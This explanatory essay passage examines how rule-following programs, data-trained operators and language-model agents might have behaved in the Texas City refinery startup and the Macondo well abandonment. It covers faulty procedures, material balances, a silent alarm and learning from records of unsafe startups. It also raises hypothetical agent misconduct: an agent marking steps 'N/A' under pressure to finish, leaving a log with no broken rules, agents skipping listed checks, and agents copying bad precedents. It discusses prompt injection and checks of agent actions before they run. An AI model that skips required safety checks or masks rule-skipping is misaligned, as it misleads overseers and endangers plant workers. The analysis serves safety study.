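Raffinate has a specific gravity of about 0.6, so 8 feet of it adds about 2 psi at the bottom of the tower and 158 feet adds about 41 psi. Comparing a pressure gauge at the bottom with one at the top would have shown the difference at once to a crew, an interlock or an automated operator, but the tower had no such gauges.

An automated operator that always follows the procedure still cannot fully replace an interlock. Procedures rank as the least reliable safeguard because people carry them out. An automated operator removes that weakness, but it still relies on the plant's ordinary instruments. At Texas City, the same transmitter supplied the reading on the screen and the signal that moved the outlet valve in automatic mode. The Board therefore recommended safety systems that work independently of the normal controls for towers where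 overfilling could be disastrous. If one instrument gives the operator a false reading, a separate system can still stop the feed.

Crews would probably have disliked the interlock as much as the 50 percent rule, because a trip in the low seventies would have interrupted most of their startups. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had bypassed a shutdown that got in their way, and a Texas City crew might have asked to do the same. But bypassing an interlock is a separate, deliberate step, and a plant can lock the bypass, record its use and require a manager's approval, while a crew can overfill a tower simply by continuing to fill it.

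BP had reasons for not adding hardware. A 1993 hazard review counted the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate safety review relied on the transmitter and alarm to conclude that overfilling was not a credible danger. Yet nobody put these instruments on the refinery's list of critical equipment, so they received little maintenance. A 2004 strategy document favored relying on people and operating controls over buying new equipment, and acknowledged that this would leave staff a shrinking margin for error. Managers could likewise treat an automated operator's obedience to the procedure as a reason not to install the interlock.

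## Which of these habits would it have adopted or failed to notice?

An automated operator that follows written rules repeats their mistakes. At Texas City the documents set no maximum level for the tower, gave an outdated pressure limit and let operators skip steps. On the Deepwater Horizon the crew worked from a plan that engineers kept changing by email. An automated operator following these instructions would have run into the same trouble as the crews, or had no rule to follow.

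### Where the rule itself was at fault

The startup procedure gave a target of 50 percent for the tower's level, but BP's list of safe operating limits gave no maximum, so operators had no stated level at which to stop filling. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, OSHA's rules required an upper limit and an account of what happens beyond it, and BP's documents had neither for this tower. They also had no instructions for lowering a high level. A fixed-rule operator could have managed without a limit while it controlled the outlet valve, because it would have kept correcting toward 50 percent. Once a person had switched the valve to manual, it would have had no control over the outflow and no rule for cutting the feed.

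The only limit BP listed for the tower was the outdated pressure of 70 pounds per square inch, so a program that used it would not have flagged a problem while the relief valves were open. A language-model agent that tried to confirm the limit might have found apparent support for it, because the reflux drum, which collected condensed liquid from the top of the tower, had a relief valve set at 70. Still, language models are well suited to comparing documents, and an agent with access to the tower's valve records and an instruction to look for conflicts could have found the correct settings in minutes.

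The permission to write "N/A" beside any step is harder to deal with, because an operator that uses it is still following the rules. A fixed-rule program would have needed a skip button, and a person would have decided when to press it. A language-model agent could have marked the step "N/A" itself, and pressure to finish would have given it a reason to. An inspector who searched the agent's log at Texas City for broken rules might then have found none. In office tests, some models found arguments for not following a rule even without such permission.

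The Board quotes an American Petroleum Institute guide's warning that once people tolerate discrepancies in a procedure, each worker has to judge which tasks are necessary, and eventually somebody's choice causes a serious accident. An agent would have had to make the same judgements, with less knowledge of the unit than an experienced worker.

Automation might have helped with the interrupted startup, which the written procedure did not cover. A sequence program keeps track of its current step, so if the night crew had paused it after filling the tower, it could have resumed in the morning at the step that puts the outlet in automatic. The valve would have opened at once, because the level was far above 50 percent. A language-model agent that began a new session in the morning would have been worse off, because its main account of the night's work would have been one logbook line that did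 not mention that the heat exchangers and piping were already full. It could have added up the night's flows from the control computer, but the procedure did not require this.

### The drum that everyone had approved

The startup procedure did not cover the design of the blowdown drum, so nothing would have prompted an automated operator to question that design. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board identified three events that, under Amoco's standard, should have led the refinery to switch to a safer system: the conversion of the tower to raffinate in 1985, the replacement of the drum with similar equipment in 1997, and the corrosion that impaired its cooling sprays in 2003. The refinery also kept a valve at the drum's base chained open so that liquid drained into the sewer, although industry guidelines advised against this for volatile, flammable liquids. An automated operator taking over the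 unit would have found the valve open and had no instruction to close it.

If a language-model agent had checked whether the drum was big enough, it would have found records suggesting that the drum was adequate. A 1993 hazard review had recommended checking whether the unit's relief valves were the right size. A contractor studied the pipes that led from the valves to the drum but left out the one from the raffinate splitter. In March 1994 an engineer wrongly concluded from the study that it covered every pipe, and the refinery closed the action. A later review repeated the recommendation, with a deadline of 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

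Three hazard reviews of the unit, in 1993, 1998 and 2003, also missed that an overfilled tower could push liquid through the relief valves and overflow the drum. The industry's guide to relief systems listed 16 causes of excess pressure, but not overfilling. An agent that had read all of this would probably have concluded that the drum was adequate. To see that it wasn't, the agent would have had to estimate how much liquid a full tower could release, which none of the reviewers had done.

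### A plan that changed by email

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that BP's last-minute changes to its plans at Macondo sometimes confused and frustrated its employees and the rig crew. Engineers in Houston emailed revisions of the abandonment plan, and the latest email served as the procedure.

A fixed-rule operator could not have kept up with the changing plan, because an engineer would have had to reprogram it for every version. The delay might have been useful, since it would have given people time to ask what each change did to the well. A language-model agent could have adopted a new plan as soon as the email arrived. Unless BP marked the reviewed versions, the agent could not have told an approved change from an engineer's latest idea.

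The final plan was also risky in itself, because its sequence of steps left only the cement at the bottom to hold back the oil and gas. An obedient agent would have followed that sequence. It might have compared the plan with BP's drilling permit and reported that they differed, but it would not have learned from the permit that the sequence was dangerous.

### The flow balance that the procedure never asked for

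At Texas City, an operator could have found the fault in the level reading by doing a material balance, which compares how much liquid entered the tower with how much left. The startup procedure neither required the board operator to calculate one nor explained how, and BP's training did not cover it.

The calculation is short. At 10:10 a.m. on 23 March, the displays showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving, so liquid was building up at this rate:

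(20,000 − 4,100) ÷ 24 = about 660 barrels an hour

A barrel is 5.61 cubic feet, which makes this about 3,720 cubic feet an hour. The tower's inside diameter was 12.5 feet, so its cross-section and the rise in level were:

π × (12.5 ÷ 2)² = about 123 square feet

3,720 ÷ 123 = about 30 feet an hour

The trays and other parts inside the tower take up little of its volume. *A Dynamic HAZOP Case Study Using the Texas City Refinery Explosion* (Isimite and Rubini, 2016) subtracts them and uses a liquid volume of 583 cubic metres, about 1 percent less than an empty cylinder of the same size.

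At 30 feet an hour, the liquid would have risen through the transmitter's 5-foot span in ten minutes. Instead, the transmitter's reading stayed just below the top of the span and then fell. The table starts the balance at the 8.85 feet the operator believed was in the tower when the feed began. It assumes that the feed stayed at 20,000 barrels a day and the extra liquid stayed in the tower.

| Time | Level on the screen | Level from the displayed flows | Level the Board calculated |
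|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 8.85 feet | 8.85 feet | About 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 52 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 69 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 95 feet | 140 feet |

The level calculated from the displayed flows is too low, partly because the displayed outflow was false. The outlet valve was shut, so probably nothing was leaving. With no outflow, the level would have risen 38 feet an hour, reaching the Board's figure of 67 feet at 11:16. The Board probably used the same flows, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not a separate measurement. Later, the gap between the true and calculated levels widened because the liquid expanded as it warmed.

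The board operator could have explained the imbalance as liquid filling the pipes and heat exchangers, since he expected some to go there. That might have satisfied him for the first half hour, when the imbalance was about 330 barrels. By 12:42 it was about 1,900 barrels, half of what the whole tower could hold, and the pipes could hardly have taken that much.

A fixed-rule operator could have repeated this calculation every few seconds, since both flows were already in the control computer. But it would have done so only if an engineer had thought to program it, and the engineers who designed the screens had put the two figures on different pages. A program could also have compared the valve's position with the metered flow through it. After the board operator closed the valve at about 9:43, the meter still showed 4,300 barrels a day, so either the valve was leaking badly or the meter was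 wrong.

Language models are trained on many descriptions of material balances, so an agent could have worked one out without being taught by BP, but it is much less certain that it would have thought to do so. In tests, agents often skip checks that their instructions list, so a plant should not count on them to perform checks that the instructions omit. A data-trained operator, which is a function fitted to past readings, has no built-in rule that liquid entering a tower must either leave or accumulate, unless its developers add one.

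### A believable reading and a silent alarm

The false level reading would have misled some automated operators, depending on how they used it. A controller set to hold the level at 50 percent would still have opened the outlet valve. But a program that followed the board operator's rule of keeping the level within the transmitter's range would have kept the valve shut and reported normal conditions until the tower overflowed.

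A language-model agent would have had to interpret the reading, and it might have made the board operator's mistake of treating the second alarm's silence as confirmation. How much weight an agent should give that silence depends on how likely the alarm was to be broken. Call this probability q. If the level is safe, the alarm is silent anyway. If the level is too high, it is silent only when broken. So silence multiplies the odds of a safe level by:

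1 ÷ q

If an alarm is broken 1 percent of the time, its silence multiplies the odds that nothing is wrong by 100. If it is broken half the time, its silence only doubles them. Maintenance workers had closed this alarm's work orders without completing the repairs, so an agent that relied on those orders would have assumed the alarm was broken about 1 percent of the time, while a person who had talked to the workers would have assumed something closer to half. These figures are only illustrations, but the mistake in the records would have made the agent far more confident than it should have been.

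The refinery's database of critical alarms listed the blowdown drum's alarm under the wrong name, "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level". An agent that searched by the drum's name would not have found the alarm, so it could not have checked when technicians had last tested it.

A rule that made the program stop the feed whenever the flow balance and the transmitter differed by 5 feet might have prevented the accident, because it would have stopped the feed at about ten o'clock. But in an ordinary startup some liquid flows into empty pipes, so the rule might also have stopped the feed unnecessarily. Engineers would have had to allow for the volume of the pipes, and somebody would have had to tell the program that the lead operator had already filled them that night.

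### Learning from startups that ended safely

A data-trained operator that imitated the crews could have acquired the habit of overfilling without anyone writing it down. It would have learned from the records of earlier startups that a reading near 100 percent requires no action and that the outlet valve often stays in manual until the swings subside.

It could not have learned from the records how dangerous this was, because the transmitter gave much the same reading for 10 feet of liquid as for 30. Startups with very different risks could therefore look identical in the data. Developers who wanted to penalise a high level would have had nothing to base the penalty on once the liquid rose above the transmitter's range.

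Training on results instead of actions has another problem, since none of the earlier startups ended in an explosion, including at least 14 in which the level went off the scale. If each startup with a high level had a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance that 14 in a row would end safely is:

(1 − p)¹⁴

The chance of 14 safe startups in a row is still 5 percent when p is 0.19. So 14 safe startups cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, an accident rate of nearly one in five. The calculation treats the startups as equally risky, which they were not, but it shows how weak the record was as evidence of safety. A training method that counted only successes would have given a high level the top score every time.

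Software that looks for anything unusual would have had a similar weakness, because it is better at catching new mistakes than old habits. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes agents for a simulated chemical plant that use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that learns the usual relationships between measurements and flags departures from them. A monitor of this kind trained on the earlier startups would not have flagged the high level or the fast heating on 23 March, because both were usual. It would have had a better chance of flagging that the outlet stayed shut for three hours while feed came in, which has no known precedent. But it might have missed even that, because the faulty meter made it look as if some liquid was leaving.

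Developers can avoid part of this problem by training an AI operator on a simulator, where an accident does no damage. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a team that built a simulator from plant data before letting its software run a purification tower. Human operators had been adjusting two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes to keep its level steady. A promotional article in the trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes a similar product, whose controller goes through hundreds of thousands of simulated runs that include situations the plant has never experienced.

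An operator could have learned to avoid overfilling the raffinate splitter by practicing many times on a simulator. The simulator's engineers would have had to include runs in which the tower overfilled, and to model the real level separately from the transmitter's reading. If they had instead tuned the simulator to match the recorded readings, the virtual tower would never have held more than about 9 feet of liquid. They would also have had to know that overfilling was dangerous in order to penalize it.

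### What an agent would have found in the logbooks

A language-model agent might have learned the same habit from written records. If it had read the logbook entries from earlier startups, it would have found many that worked, and the signed checklists would have made the plant seem in better condition than a walk through the unit would have.

Some records were false. After a review in 2001, the refinery was supposed to give the unit's operators a simulator or regular drills in which they talked through emergencies. Its paperwork recorded that it had set up a drill programme, but internal audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence of one. An agent that relied on this paperwork would have overestimated the crew's ability to handle an emergency.

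In experiments, some leading models copied bad precedents once told to stay consistent with the past. But those experiments used short written scenarios, and no published test seems to have given an agent several years of refinery logs to learn from.

The agent would also have had good reasons to doubt the procedure. Its leak test called for more pressure than the tower's relief valves allowed, and its steps for the tower's level seemed inconsistent with almost every startup on record. An agent might reasonably have concluded that both were out of date. It would have been right about the leak test but dangerously wrong about the level, and it could not have learned this from the records of past startups. It would have needed to know why somebody had chosen 50 percent for the level, which the procedure did not explain.

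The agent would have helped most by reporting the conflict. It could have told managers that most startups went beyond the transmitter's range, which engineers and supervisors later said they did not know, and asked which practice to follow. Any program with access to the control computer could have sent this message, but it would have helped only if a manager read and acted on it.

### Would staff have gone on checking it?

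The tower at Texas City already had a small automated operator, the controller on its outlet valve, and people there often switched it to manual during startups. They would probably have done the same to a larger automated operator if it had held the tower's liquid level at 50 percent and the furnace had tripped as they feared.

If the automated operator had caused no trouble, staff might instead have stopped checking it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a similar argument about AI products in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger applies Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to companies that let language models take important actions after reading text from untrusted sources. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique known as prompt injection. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and Rehberger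 argues that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, then lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time".

This is an argument by analogy, and the passages Willison quotes don't show how many companies have relaxed their checks. It also concerns deliberate attacks, while the threat at Texas City was a badly calibrated instrument. But the process Rehberger describes requires only that failures be rare and that supervisors judge by results. Both were true at the refinery, and managers there had already relied on a safety programme whose reports nobody had switched on.

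The refinery's handling of other software supports his worry. In October 2002 it installed a computer system to manage maintenance, but did not set it up to report on equipment that kept needing repair, such as the high-level alarms on the tower and the blowdown drum. The refinery also moved much of its training to computer courses. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to eight. These figures also cover BP's other sites in the area. The department's head at the time of the accident described the change as a business decision to minimise costs.

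Managers might have seen an automated operator as another chance to save money. In 1999 they had merged two board operators' jobs into one. If they had cut staff again, fewer people would have been left to notice a mistake, and those people would have had less practice at starting the tower by hand. A simulator could have kept their skills up, but the training department had pressed for simulators since 2000 without success. After the explosion, the department's head wrote that BP could have bought several for every unit with the money the accident would cost.

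Staff would therefore probably have chosen the worse of two automated operators. One that held the level at 50 percent and sometimes tripped the furnace would have annoyed them every few months, while one that had learned from the records to fill the tower high would have started it smoothly and looked more competent. After a year of such startups, managers could have cited its good record to argue against keeping a second person at the controls.

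### Has anyone tested an AI system on these accidents?

No published simulation seems to have put an AI system in control of the tower at Texas City or the pressure test at Macondo. Any judgment about how one would have behaved therefore rests on its design and on tests in other settings.

Much of what such a test would need already exists for Texas City. Isimite and Rubini used commercial software to simulate the filling of the tower, from the start of the feed at night to the explosion. They replaced the distillation column with a simple tank, because the tower was only filling and no separation was taking place, and they reduced the 35 hydrocarbons in the feed to four groups. In their simulation the feed began to vaporise at about 1:10 p.m., a few minutes before the real tower overflowed. They wanted to improve hazard reviews, so their model followed the known events and did not include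 an operator making decisions. An earlier team had failed to simulate the flow beyond the relief valves, so this kind of model could show whether an automated operator overfills the tower but not what happens afterwards.

*OperAItor* comes closest to testing language-model agents in this role. Its simulated plant has a reactor that feeds a ten-tray distillation column, with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions that can shut equipment down. Vyas and Mercangöz gave four language models 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the models, and a check on each proposed action before the plant carried it out, between five and eight did, depending on the model.

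The type of check made a large difference for the fourth and smallest model. The plant stopped 13 times with no check, 15 times when another language model judged the model's proposals, and seven times when fixed rules did. In four of the scenarios, all involving lost cooling, no single action available to the agents could have prevented a stop.

These results do not carry over easily to Texas City. The agents could not bypass the simulated plant's safety functions, while the raffinate splitter had no automatic protection against a high liquid level. The benchmark also counts a stop as a financial loss, although stopping the startup would have been by far the best outcome on 23 March. An agent selected for avoiding stops might have kept the feed running.

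The main safeguard that researchers propose for such agents is to check each action before it is carried out. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use the language model as a planner and check its every proposal externally, either against fixed rules or in a simulation. *From Detection to Action* (2026) takes a similar approach and argues that language models cannot yet handle faults reliably enough for a dangerous plant. One reason it gives is that developers rarely check an agent's actions against the plant's interlocks and operating limits beforehand.

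At Texas City such a check would have had to use BP's faulty limits, so it could have approved the actions that filled the tower. A check by simulation would have had a similar problem, because a simulation based on BP's documents would have contained BP's mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their checking program an exact copy of the simulated plant, but no real refinery has an exact model of itself.

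A useful experiment would be to run the same agent through the Texas City startup twice on a simulator, once with only the written procedure and once with the records of the 18 earlier startups added. If it filled the tower higher the second time, the difference would measure how much of the crews' habit it had picked up. A third run, adding a supervisor's message asking it to start the tower the usual way, would show whether an ordinary request could lead it to adopt the rest of the habit.
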